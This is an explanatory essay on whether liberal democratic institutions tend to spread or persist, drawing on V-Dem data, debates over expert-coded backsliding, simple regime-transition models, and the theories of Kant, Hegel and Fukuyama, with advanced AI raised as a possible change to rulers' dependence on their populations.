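# Whether Institutions Converge on Liberal Forms under Advanced Technology

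## Liberal institutions and how common they are

Liberal institutions are competitive elections, individual rights, legal limits on rulers, and markets based on private property. Political thinkers have long disagreed about whether societies tend towards them. Some, most famously the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, have held that liberal democracy is the end point of political development. Others think it depends on recent conditions that could end, chiefly that rulers needed the labour, taxes and military service of large numbers of people and so had to bargain with them. Advanced AI makes the disagreement pressing because it might remove that need. A government whose machines did most of the work and much of the fighting could perhaps keep its revenue and army without its population's consent, and it is unclear whether liberal institutions would then survive or even spread.

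The most important threshold in this argument is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The systems of late 2026 fall short of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claimed that the company had a system that could complete well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that a person still had to step in on over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

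### Four parts that can come apart

Political scientists use "regime" to mean the rules that determine who governs a state and what those rulers may not do. These rules include elections, rights and legal limits, but not markets, which are part of the economy and can flourish under almost any regime. In colonial Hong Kong, the British government appointed the governor, yet courts enforced contracts and private firms ran most of the economy. Under Chinese rule, Hong Kong still has private firms and a stock exchange, and it still has no competitive election for its top office.

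El Salvador has the opposite combination. It holds multiparty presidential elections, but *Autocracy 2025* (2026), from the analysis site Re: Russia, describes how President Nayib Bukele targeted critics of a constitutional reform that abolished presidential term limits. Legal limits can also exist where few people vote. In nineteenth-century Britain, Parliament and the courts constrained the crown while most adults could not vote.

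A forecast that liberal democracy will spread, or that it will disappear, combines several separate forecasts. A future state could plausibly keep its markets but stop holding elections, or continue to hold elections that no longer constrain anyone.

### How V-Dem measures democracy

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has made the most detailed attempt to measure the political parts. It asks researchers and other specialists narrow questions about countries they know, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Typically five or more experts answer each question, and a statistical model combines their answers, giving less weight to experts who often disagree with the rest.

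V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two halves. One is an electoral index with five components: the share of adults with the right to vote, whether officials win office by election, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem combines these once by adding and once by multiplying, then averages the two results. It includes multiplication because each component is close to necessary for electoral democracy, and addition alone might give a high score to a country that counts ballots flawlessly but has no free press. The other half covers checks on the executive by courts and legislature, the rule of law and civil liberties. Neither half has a component for how the economy is organised, so the index is at best a weak guide to what happens to markets.

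A simpler classification based on the same data sorts countries into four regime types. The table defines each type and gives the number of countries in it at the end of 2025, as reported in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

| Regime type | Defining features | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% |
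| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections for the executive, with satisfactory suffrage, expression and association | 56 | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little freedom or fairness around them | 57 | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% |

That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. Thirteen of the democracies and eight of the autocracies are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. Nord and colleagues therefore give a range of 74 to 95 for the number of democracies, which quite possibly still outnumber autocracies. The number of liberal democracies has certainly fallen far from its peak of 45 in 2009.

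### Counting countries and counting people

For the average citizen of the world, Nord and colleagues calculate, the level of democracy has fallen back to where it stood in 1978. That figure comes from a population-weighted average, in which each country's score counts in proportion to the number of people who live there. An ordinary average, in which the Seychelles count as much as India, produces a milder story:

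- By population, the index has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak of 0.39, back to the level of 1978.
- By country, it has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak of 0.41, back to the level of 1995.

Weighting countries by population and counting them equally are both legitimate. Weighting by population is better for measuring how many people enjoy democratic rights. Counting countries equally is better for judging whether societies tend towards one form of government, because each country is something like a separate trial, though not a fully independent one, since countries copy and coerce each other. By that count, the recent decline in democracy is real but modest. V-Dem's steering committee, in a statement calmer in tone than the annual report, notes that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

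The population figures also depend heavily on how India is classified. *The world has recently become less democratic* (Our World in Data, 2022, since updated) reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of the difference. V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy, but the Lexical Index still counts it as a democracy. Counting India as a democracy would lower the share of people living under autocracy from 74% to about 57%. The other major measures also record a democratic decline in India, however, so the decline should not be dismissed as an artefact of V-Dem's classification.

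The United States is the second country that moves the totals. For the first time in over fifty years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. V-Dem has more than 25,000 yearly country scores going back to 1789, and they include only 36 larger one-year drops. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. The margin of error on the 2025 score runs from 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall is unlikely to be just noise. The new classification is less certain, because Nord and colleagues mark the United States as a country that could still belong in the higher category. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries by a different method, still rated the United States "free", as The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy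 Another Terrible Score* pointed out.

Nearly all of the drop in the US score is in civil liberties, freedom of expression and limits on the executive. The electoral components barely changed, but V-Dem rescores the election-specific questions only in years with a national election, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 election. The midterm elections in November 2026 will provide the first new evidence.

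The decline in the United States is an instance of autocratization, a sustained loss of democratic qualities from any starting level. The term covers both a democracy that loses some of its checks and a dictatorship that closes its last independent newspaper. V-Dem's researchers apply it once a run of yearly declines adds up to at least 0.1 on the electoral index. By that rule, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025, down from a record 50 in 2021, and 18 were democratizing. The drop might mean that the trend has peaked, but Nord and colleagues are wary of saying so, partly because some episodes, including Russia's and Türkiye's, ended only once the country had become a stable autocracy.

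### Do the experts exaggerate?

All of this depends on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng asked whether the experts' standards had changed rather than the countries they score. They collected indicators that need little interpretation instead. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of a term with no legal right to run again in 234 cases. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, but the rate shows no clear trend. The evidence on the press is mixed, with more journalists in jail since about 2000 and fewer murdered since about 2008. An index that averages twelve such indicators kept rising slowly after 2000, while the expert-based scores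 slipped.

One of their explanations is a shift in mood that all the experts share. In their model,

change in the average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias.

If a decade of headlines about democratic decline makes every expert a little harsher, the second term turns negative and the average falls even though no government has changed its behavior. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for an expert who is always harsh, but it is much less able to correct for experts who all become harsher together. Little and Meng also allow for a different explanation, that leaders have switched to methods too subtle for simple indicators to detect.

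*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, by Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers, argues against attributing the declines in V-Dem's scores to growing pessimism among its experts. General pessimism should lower scores for nearly every country and indicator. Between 2012 and 2022, however, scores fell significantly in 32 countries, rose in 11, and did not clearly change in more than 100. They fell mainly on measures of censorship and the repression of civil society rather than the conduct of elections. More pessimistic experts should also want to lower their own earlier scores, but fewer than 1.4% of experts revised any score for the variables that make up the electoral index, and the revisions did not lean towards pessimism.

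They also criticize the rival index, which gives the existence of term limits the same weight as the right to vote. On its seven-point scale for legislative competition, the bottom five points all describe legislatures in which the opposition holds no seats, so a government can misbehave a great deal before its score changes. Freedom House's *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* traces the disagreement to the range of indicators each side uses. But Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, their model probably could not correct for it.

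Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) later tested that weak point in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. They asked about half, chosen at random, to think about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. This group gave their country an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), compared with 0.35 in the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Oddly, the same prompt did make experts significantly more pessimistic about the quality of local restaurants.

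The experiment makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one. The margin of error allows for an effect of up to about a tenth of the scale, and one survey question is a weak substitute for ten years of alarming news that the experts in both groups had already absorbed. Even a small bias would matter, because country averages are down by only 10%.

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* uses a more elaborate method to estimate democracy scores from observable facts, and finds stasis or at most a modest decline. Little and Meng answer their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*. They note that none of the replies disputes their central finding about elections, and they ask the critics why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have weakened rights and checks so much. Voters may punish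 the attempt, or there may be fewer attempts than the headlines imply.

I think the most defensible reading is that competitive elections have held up fairly well across the world, while rights and legal limits have probably eroded in a minority of countries, some of them very large. Little and Meng's data stop around 2020, so they have no bearing on the American case.

### The long record

The first states formed in Mesopotamia and Egypt about five thousand years ago, and kings, emperors and small elites have run them for nearly all of the time since. Classical Athens and a few city republics let some of their men vote. Elected national government goes back only about two hundred years. Our World in Data describes democracies as nearly absent in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and V-Dem counts only 36 as recently as 1975. Governing parties almost never lost elections in the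 early nineteenth century, but by the 2000s they lost about a third of the time. The rise of democracy had long interruptions in the 1930s, when more than half of the world's democracies broke down, and again in the 1960s and 1970s. Both times democracy later recovered and reached new highs. Two centuries is about 4% of the history of states, and forecasters disagree about how much anyone can predict from a trend of that length.

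## What it means for institutions to converge

Convergence is the movement of societies from different starting points towards the same institutional form. The spread of democracy since 1800 looks like an example. People who expect this spread to continue think the number of democracies will rise, and they usually also assume that democracies last, that they are good, and that the change will come soon enough to make a difference. Any one of these four claims can be false while the other three are true.

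### Four claims

An institution can do well where it exists without societies in general moving towards it. Since 1874, for example, Swiss citizens have been able to force a national vote on almost any new law by collecting enough signatures. The arrangement has lasted, the Swiss have benefited from it, and many people admire it, but few other countries have adopted it.

Liberal democracy did not prove stable in Hungary. The country moved to it quickly after 1989, as did several of its neighbours, and most Hungarians had good reason to want it. Hungary was still a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took power in 2010, but Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy from 2018, and by 2025 its score on the Liberal Democracy Index had fallen by 0.45.

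Hereditary monarchy fails only on desirability. States in ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia and China all arrived at it early in their history, and it lasted for thousands of years, but few people today would choose to live under it.

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, almost every country that holds elections has since done the same, and reversals are rare. But Swiss men did not let women vote in federal elections until 1971, after several generations of Swiss women had lived and died without the right. Timing also matters in the argument about AI. If societies need three hundred years to converge on liberal institutions, and AI changes the conditions for government within thirty, the long-run tendency may never have time to take effect.

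People often use evidence for one claim as if it supported the others. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that markets under democratic government are the best approach to the far future. They could be right even if most societies end up with something else.

### Attractors, absorbing states and path dependence

An attractor is a state to which a system tends to return after a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. South Korean democracy behaved this way in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the National Assembly voted it down within hours, and Nord and colleagues list the country as a liberal democracy at the end of 2025. An attractor's basin is the range of starting points from which a system moves to it. A large enough push can send a country out of the basin, so liberal democracy could be an attractor even if some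 countries lost it permanently. For all societies to converge on liberal democracy, its basin would have to include all of them.

It is hard to say how strongly democracies tend to recover from decline. Of the 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have become autocracies. Nord and colleagues infer that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive. However, their list is a poor basis for a survival rate because it covers only declines still under way. It leaves out Poland, which has turned back towards democracy, as well as completed breakdowns like Türkiye's.

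An absorbing state is one that a system never leaves once it has entered. The "eternity clause" in Germany's constitution is meant to make democracy absorbing by forbidding any amendment that abolishes the democratic order. The clause binds legislators, but it could not stop a coup or an invading army. No regime has yet proved absorbing, although observation could not prove that a regime will never end. Whether AI could make one permanent is a separate question.

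A system has multiple equilibria when it can remain stable in two or more different conditions. Korea was one country until 1945, with one language and a shared history, and its two halves now have regimes about as different as any two in the world. Both regimes have lasted for decades. If politics works like this, countries may all become stable without becoming alike.

Path dependence means the outcome depends on particular events along the way as well as on general conditions. Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, compares Portugal after 1974 with Egypt after 2011. In both countries the army removed a dictator and then allowed elections. In Portugal, attempts at a counter-coup failed and democracy took hold. In Egypt, the army overthrew the elected government in 2013. Randahl stresses that at several points either country could have gone the other way.

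### A two-state model

A small model makes it easier to see what a trend can and cannot establish. Suppose every country is either a democracy or an autocracy. Each year, an autocracy becomes a democracy with probability *p*, and a democracy fails with probability *q*. If *D* is the share of countries that are democracies, then

next year's share = *D* + *p*(1 − *D*) − *qD*.

The share stops changing when gains equal losses, that is, when *p*(1 − *D*) = *qD*. Solving for *D* gives the long-run share:

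*D\** = *p* / (*p* + *q*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.01, the long-run share of democracies is two thirds. Any gap from that share shrinks by *p* + *q*, or 3%, every year, so it halves in about 23 years. A world with no democracies and a world with only democracies would both end up at two thirds, so this model has no path dependence.

In the long run, the share of countries that are democracies converges, but individual countries keep switching between democracy and autocracy. In a world of 180 countries, 120 would be democracies and 60 would be autocracies, and an average of 1.2 countries a year would switch in each direction.

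The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, while how fast the world approaches it depends on their sum. Dividing both rates by ten leaves the share at two thirds but stretches the time to close half the gap from 23 years to about 230. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the long-run share but disagree about whether anyone alive today will see the world get close to it.

Suppose a new technology, perhaps automated surveillance and policing, makes autocracies one-tenth as likely to democratize and democracies twice as likely to fail.

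| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that an autocracy democratizes (*p*) | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Yearly chance that a democracy fails (*q*) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Long-run share of democracies | 67% | 9% |
| Time to close half the gap | 23 years | 31 years |
| Average life of a democracy | 100 years | 50 years |
| Average life of an autocracy | 50 years | 500 years |

If the world starts with 10% democracies and spends a century at the first set of rates, the share rises every year and reaches 64%. If the technology arrives then, the share drops to about 37% over the next 31 years and keeps falling. A historian with perfect records of that first century could not have predicted the reversal from them. A trend towards a form of government shows where the present rates lead, but we need to know what causes those rates to know whether they will last.

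### Regimes in between

Real countries are often neither full democracies nor full autocracies. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Long-Run Equilibrium for the Proportion of Competitive Regimes*, add semi-democracies to the calculation. Let *p* again be the rate at which dictatorships turn into another regime and *b* the rate at which that regime breaks down, with subscripts for democracy and semi-democracy. Their result can then take this form:

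*D\** = (*p*<sub>D</sub>/*b*<sub>D</sub>) / (1 + *p*<sub>D</sub>/*b*<sub>D</sub> + *p*<sub>S</sub>/*b*<sub>S</sub>).

If the first set of rates for democracies stays the same, but dictatorships also become semi-democracies at a rate of 0.02 a year and semi-democracies revert to dictatorships at 0.04, then full democracies settle at 57% of countries, semi-democracies at 14% and dictatorships at 29%.

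Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, fitted the same idea to historical data. The Polity project, an older alternative to V-Dem, scores each country yearly from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Klimm counted how often countries moved from each score to every other between 1800 and 2018, and turned the counts into a 21-by-21 table of yearly probabilities. Countries at the extremes rarely change score. A full autocracy has a 97.5% chance of keeping its score for another year, compared with about 78% for a country at zero.

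If those probabilities held for ever, 46% of countries would end up as full democracies, 26% as partial democracies and 28% as autocracies. The world would need about 400 years to get within one percentage point of those figures. A typical full democracy would last 244 years before it became an autocracy, and a typical full autocracy would take 69 years to become a democracy.

The projected share of autocracies rises until 2063, when it peaks at 34%, and then declines. It rises at first because many countries are currently partial democracies, which in the short run are more likely to become autocracies than full democracies. The two-state model cannot produce this rise and fall, because its share of autocracies always moves directly towards the long-run value. A few decades of democratic decline would therefore not refute a forecast of eventual democratic gains, though they would make the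 forecast hard to test.

Klimm finds no statistical evidence that liberal democracy will become universal. This is partly because the method assigns a small positive probability to every change of score, including changes that no country has ever made. No regime is permanent in such a model, so the long-run share of liberal democracies could not have been exactly 100%, whatever the data contained. But the estimated long-run share of autocracies, 28%, does come from the data and is well above zero.

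Klimm also got similar long-run results from different parts of the period, which is some evidence that the rates can hold for a long time. But the upward rate must have risen at least once, because autocracies almost never became democracies before 1800. Klimm accepts that the estimated upward rates are probably too high, because they come from two unusually good centuries for democracy.

### Age, wealth and waves

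In the two-state model, a democracy in its first year is exactly as likely to fail as one in its hundredth. Randahl finds instead that the risk of another regime change is highest soon after the last one and then tapers off. This may be because democracies become more stable with age, or because the fragile ones fail early and leave the more stable ones. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008), tried to distinguish democracies that have consolidated from those that have merely been lucky so far. His later *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) found that new democracies become safer from military coups over time, but not from takeovers by their own elected leaders, the kind of decline that Hungary went through.

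*Democratic Transitions* (Epstein, Bates and colleagues, 2006) found that richer countries are more likely to leave autocracy and to stay fully democratic, while partial democracies are the most volatile and least predictable group.

The model also leaves out the influence countries have on one another. Gleditsch and Ward, in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (2006), found that a country's chances of a transition depend strongly on what happens around it. In 2011, protests in Tunisia set off upheavals in Egypt and Libya within weeks. Upheavals that spread this way can move many countries in the same direction at once, and political scientists often describe the history of democracy as a series of waves.

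Randahl tested whether each new wave means the underlying forces have changed by building a simulation in which they stay constant. It covers every independent country month by month from 1791 to 2023. Each month, a country may undergo a coup, a liberalization or some other change of regime, and its V-Dem electoral score may rise or fall. The chances depend on the regime's age and on recent events in the region and the world. The simulation does not include technology or economic growth.

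Over 1,000 runs, chance and contagion alone produced about as many waves in the simulation as occurred in real history. About a third of runs had a wave of autocratization after 2000, but only 1.4% had one as deep as the real decline. Randahl calls that rare but plausible. It could also be a sign that something has changed, although one unusual event is weak evidence either way. The simulation draws on real history too, since new countries enter with their actual scores and a correction keeps the runs from straying too far from the record. Its success therefore shows only that the past is compatible with unchanging forces.

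Randahl then ran the simulation forward to 2100. The global average passed its 2010 peak at some point in 66% of runs, with a median date of 2042, but only 45% of runs ended the century above that peak. These forecasts assume that the old rates continue, so they can't be used to judge the effects of a technology that might change those rates.

### Whether attractors stay in place

*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the stable forms of government can themselves change. The paper compresses V-Dem's data for 1900 to 2021 into a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from autocracy to democracy, and the other captures a trade-off between civil liberties and the capacity to hold elections. The paper then measures how long countries starting at each point stayed nearby in four successive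 thirty-year periods.

Only the democratic region has remained stable since 1900. Between 1900 and 1930 there was also a stable region in the middle of the map, which contained colonies such as South Africa and monarchies such as Hungary and Japan. It had lost its stability by the middle of the century, as empires and monarchies collapsed. A new stable region formed at the autocratic end, where Albania barely moved for decades, but it has weakened somewhat since 1990.

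Both sides of the dispute can cite this evidence. Liberal democracy has been the most durable form of the past 120 years, lasting through two world wars and the end of the colonial empires. But in 1920 the middle region could also have seemed an established, stable form of government, and it proved unstable within a generation.

Uhlig and colleagues also found that countries do not settle onto a shared path. Some keep the same regime for a century while others move abruptly from one regime to another, and the average over one country's history does not approach the average across countries. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) likewise found that established democracies drift very little, while electoral autocracies close to breakdown move unusually far. In Uhlig and colleagues' data, the time countries spend in a regime varies so widely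 that an average lifetime, like the 100 years in the two-state model, may not be meaningful.

However, their map understates the stability of the most stable regimes. If a country never left its neighbourhood during the observed period, they dropped its stay from the average because they could not tell how long it would last. This discards the longest stays, such as that of Switzerland, which has been in the democratic region since the data begin.

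## Theories that give history a goal

Counts of regime changes can show that democracy has spread, but not why it spread or whether the cause still operates. Some philosophers have offered an explanation that covers all of history. They hold that human nature and conflict push societies towards a particular kind of free government, whatever individuals intend.

Teleological theories of history explain historical change by the end towards which that change tends. Such explanations are uncontroversial for deliberate acts, such as builders digging foundations in order to have a house. But nobody designs the course of human history, so a teleological theory has to explain how people with conflicting plans could arrive at a result that none of them planned.

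### Kant and unsocial sociability

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant addressed this problem in his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. He observed that people marry for private reasons, yet the number of marriages in a large country is fairly regular from year to year. He suggested that history might likewise follow a pattern that nobody intends.

Kant assumed that every natural capacity of a creature must eventually develop fully. No one lives long enough to perfect human reason, so he thought the species must do it over many generations. He argued that this requires a society that gives people as much freedom as is compatible with the freedom of others, with laws strong enough to enforce the limits.

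People reach this goal through what Kant called their unsocial sociability. They want company but also want everything their own way. Because they expect resistance from their neighbours, they overcome their laziness and develop their talents in order to outrank them. The same rivalry makes life without law unbearable, so they submit to a common authority. Law makes their competition useful. Kant compared them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach past the others for light.

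Kant thought states then go through the same process with one another. Wars, the cost of armaments and mounting debts wear them down until they give up their lawless freedom and join a federation that protects even its smallest member. He thought no state could perfect its own constitution before this happened, because states that are always preparing for war neglect the education of their citizens.

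Kant concluded that humanity could approach perfection but never reach it, because people need a master to make them obey the law, and the master is also human and will abuse power if nobody stands above him. He also did not predict democracy in the modern sense. The essay calls for a just constitution and personal freedom under law but does not mention voting.

Much of Kant's argument depends on a view of biology that Darwin later made obsolete. Kant thought a useless organ would contradict the orderliness of nature, but some cave fish have the remains of eyes that cannot see. Evolution does not guarantee that any capacity, including reason, will develop fully.

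One argument in the essay does not depend on that assumption. Kant argued that a ruler who stops people from pursuing their own welfare damages commerce and so weakens the state against its rivals. Rulers who understand this will gradually remove restrictions, out of ambition rather than kindness. This is an ordinary causal claim, and it could fail if the state had no serious rivals or found a way to grow rich without free citizens. It also depends on rulers knowing their own interest, a condition Kant stated.

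Kant also wrote that history reveals "something, but very little" of its path, and he compared tracing that path to working out the sun's course among the stars from the few observations then available. He offered his idea as a guide for arranging the facts of history, not as a replacement for the work of historians. He hoped that belief in progress might help bring it about.

### Hegel and the struggle for recognition

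A generation later, another German philosopher, G. W. F. Hegel, described history as the growth of freedom. He thought that only the ruler was free in the ancient despotisms, that some people were free in Greece and Rome, and that everyone is free in the modern state, at least in principle. The main idea Fukuyama took from Hegel was his explanation of what drives this growth. Fukuyama relied on the interpretation of Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s.

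According to this account, people will risk their lives to have others acknowledge their worth. Hegel imagined two people fighting only for this recognition. One gives in from fear of death and becomes the slave, and the other becomes the master. Neither gets what he wanted, because the slave has no recognition and the master has it only from someone he does not regard as an equal. Unequal societies are therefore unstable until citizens recognise one another as equals and the state confirms this by giving them all the same rights.

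Hegel saw that solution in the principles of the French Revolution. Kojève dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena and brought those principles to Hegel's part of Germany. Kojève knew that wars and revolutions had continued after 1806, but he meant that nobody would find a better principle than equal freedom, and that the rest of the world would take time to adopt it. Karl Marx also believed that history had a final stage, but he expected it to be communism.

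### Fukuyama's argument

By 1989 communist governments were in trouble across Eastern Europe, and Marx's ending looked unlikely. That summer Fukuyama published an essay called "The End of History?" in the American magazine The National Interest. He developed it into a book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientific knowledge accumulates, and it makes countries richer and better armed. Countries that want to stay prosperous and independent have to adopt it, and in doing so they become more alike and more capitalist.
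2. People want recognition as well as wealth and safety. Once they have some education and a decent standard of living, they demand recognition as equals.
3. Liberal democracy with a market economy satisfies both the desire for wealth and the desire for recognition, and its principles contain no flaw serious enough to bring it down.
4. No rival system does the same.
5. Therefore no other ideal of government can replace liberal democracy for good.

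Fukuyama needed the second premise because he did not think science and economics alone led to democracy. Japan after 1868, Bismarck's Germany and modern Singapore all combined advanced technology and capitalism with authoritarian rule, while the United States became a democracy before it industrialised.

Many critics attacked claims that Francis Fukuyama had not made. He did not say that wars, coups and other large events would stop. He expected some countries to fail to become stable democracies and others to lapse back into dictatorship or theocracy. The United States was not his model of the final society either. In *After the "end of history"*, an afterword to the 2006 edition of his book, he called the European Union a closer match because it tries to move beyond national sovereignty and power politics. He also described his view as only weakly deterministic, meaning that leaders and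 voters could still make a large difference.

Even so, Fukuyama does forecast in the book that history will eventually lead most of humanity to liberal democracy. This differs from the claim about ideals, because each coup that lasts is evidence against the forecast, while liberal democracy could remain the best available ideal after any number of coups. He gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to refute.

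### Does science push all societies the same way?

The first premise explains a good deal. Japan's rulers reorganised their country after 1868 because they feared domination by better-armed Western powers. Such military competition can force a government to adopt foreign technology whether or not its people want it. Fukuyama also argued that central planning could produce the heavy industry of 1950s Europe but not an economy based on information and innovation. The Soviet Union's stagnation and China's decision to introduce markets from the late 1970s both fit that claim.

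However, knowledge can accumulate steadily without having a steady effect on politics. Fukuyama made this point himself in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*. Nineteenth-century industry needed large factories and mass production, he said, and so favoured centralised government. The internet spread information and power more widely, which people expected to help democracy, but it also weakened the sources that citizens had relied on for a common set of facts. He found it hard to see how democracy could work without those shared facts. If the political effects of technology can reverse within two centuries, we cannot tell where politics is going from the growth of science alone.

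### Do people want recognition as equals?

Fukuyama's best evidence that people want more than wealth comes from three countries that grew richer under authoritarian governments. If people cared only about comfort and safety, he argued, they would have been content to live in Franco's Spain, or in South Korea or Brazil under military rule. All three countries had become democracies by the time he wrote.

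Singapore is an awkward case for Francis Fukuyama. In 2006 he suggested that once a country's income passes about $6,000 a head, it is likely to have a property-owning middle class and a level of education that lead people to demand a say in government. Singapore passed that figure long ago, but the party that governed it at independence in 1965 is still in power.

Wanting recognition is also different from wanting *equal* recognition. Fukuyama uses the Greek word *thymos* for the part of human character that demands respect. It can be a wish to be treated as an equal, which he calls isothymia, or as a superior, which he calls megalothymia. Hegel's story is supposed to show that superiority cannot satisfy anyone, because the master's only admirers are people he despises. But real aristocrats also got recognition from one another at court, through marriage and in duels over honour, and many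 seem to have been satisfied with this for several centuries.

People may also seek recognition for their nation or faith rather than for themselves. Fukuyama calls this desire less rational because it depends on arbitrary distinctions between groups. That may be a good moral criticism, but people do not necessarily give up a source of pride just because it is arbitrary. Fukuyama also concedes that liberal societies need some of this group pride, because democracy works better when citizens take pride in their institutions and belong to close communities, many of which grew out of religion or ethnicity.

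### The last man

Critics on the left doubt the third premise because capitalism leaves some people poor, and others look down on the poor or don't notice them, so people with equal rights on paper still receive unequal respect. Fukuyama took this criticism seriously but thought one from the right was more powerful. Friedrich Nietzsche had described a "last man" who has comfort and security and no longer strives for anything. Equal recognition might satisfy such a person completely, but others would find that life contemptible and want to prove themselves superior, by violence if necessary.

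The best-known worry about Fukuyama's theory is part of the theory. His 1989 essay already called the end of history a sad time, and the Los Angeles Times' *Does Democratic Wave Signal History's End?* reported that he conceded history might resume. In the Walker interview he went further and sided with Hegel, who thought wars would continue at the end of history, against Kojève, who thought they would not. He said that people who live in peace and comfort will create danger for themselves, and he saw this desire for danger behind much of today's political turmoil.

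Business was supposed to be a safe outlet for ambitious people, because it made them rich and kept them away from armies and governments. Fukuyama now cites Donald Trump and Elon Musk as men whose desire for superiority has led them into politics. According to Jacobin's interview *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), he similarly explains Trump and Vladimir Putin in his new memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, as men who long for an age of heroic conflict.

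This explanation is difficult to test because it can account for both support for liberal democracy, as satisfaction, and revolt against it, as boredom with its success. It does imply that boredom should be strongest where democracy is oldest and safest, but the pattern is mixed. Hungary had been a democracy for only about twenty years when Orbán began to dismantle its checks on power, while Switzerland, a much older democracy, has kept its own. The United States fits the theory better. Falling incomes, immigration or distrust of officials could produce the same revolts, and Fukuyama's argument offers no way to separate their effects from the last man's restlessness.

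### Rival ideals

The Los Angeles Times listed early objections to the claim that liberalism had no serious competitors. Communism might revive, liberalism might split, new ideologies might appear, and Eastern European countries might turn to authoritarian rule. Hungary did turn to authoritarian rule for a time, but without a new ideology that other regions wanted to adopt.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many critics proposed Islam as the exception to Fukuyama's theory. He replied in 2006 that believers reinterpret their religions from one generation to the next, and that Christians once used Christianity to defend slavery. He blamed Arab political conditions rather than Islam for the shortage of democracies in the Middle East, and he pointed to Indonesia, Turkey, Mali and Senegal as reasonably successful democracies with Muslim majorities. Turkey has since become an autocracy,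 and soldiers overthrew Mali's elected government in 2020. But Senegal's voters brought an opposition candidate to power in 2024, so the more modest claim that Islam does not rule out democracy still holds.

His former teacher Samuel Huntington made a broader objection, that liberal institutions grew out of Western Christianity and would not take root elsewhere. Fukuyama answered that the scientific method also came from early modern Europe, yet anyone can use it. The comparison shows that an idea can spread beyond the place where it began, but not that liberal institutions will. A vaccine works whatever the patient believes, but a constitution works only if enough people accept its rules, and Huntington doubted that enough people outside the West would.

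Nationalism raises a different problem, because a nationalist government does not need foreigners to admire it. Russia, Iran and North Korea share few ideals, and few people elsewhere want to copy any of them, but each government can survive at home. So even if liberal democracy is the only ideal with worldwide appeal, the forecast that most of humanity will live under it could be false. Today 74% of people live under something else.

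China is the rival that Fukuyama takes most seriously. He told Walker that he would be refuted if, in another fifty years, China were the leading power, as the United States has been, and everyone wanted to emulate it. He added that "we're halfway there", partly because democracies had performed so badly. The test is demanding, since China would have to become a model for others as well as a success, but it is useful because it makes his theory falsifiable.

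### No end of history without an end of technology

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, by the late 1990s Fukuyama had identified a flaw he considered worse than any of these: history could not end as long as natural science continued. This changed his mind, although Russia's stalled reforms and the Asian financial crisis had not.

He developed this thought in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a book about biotechnology. In his theory, liberal democracy is final because it suits human nature. If people could alter human nature, by editing genes that children inherit or by giving drugs that change behaviour, a different form of government might suit the altered nature. Christianity Today's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a conversation about the book, noted that he still saw countries converging on liberal democracy but now regarded science as the unpredictable factor.

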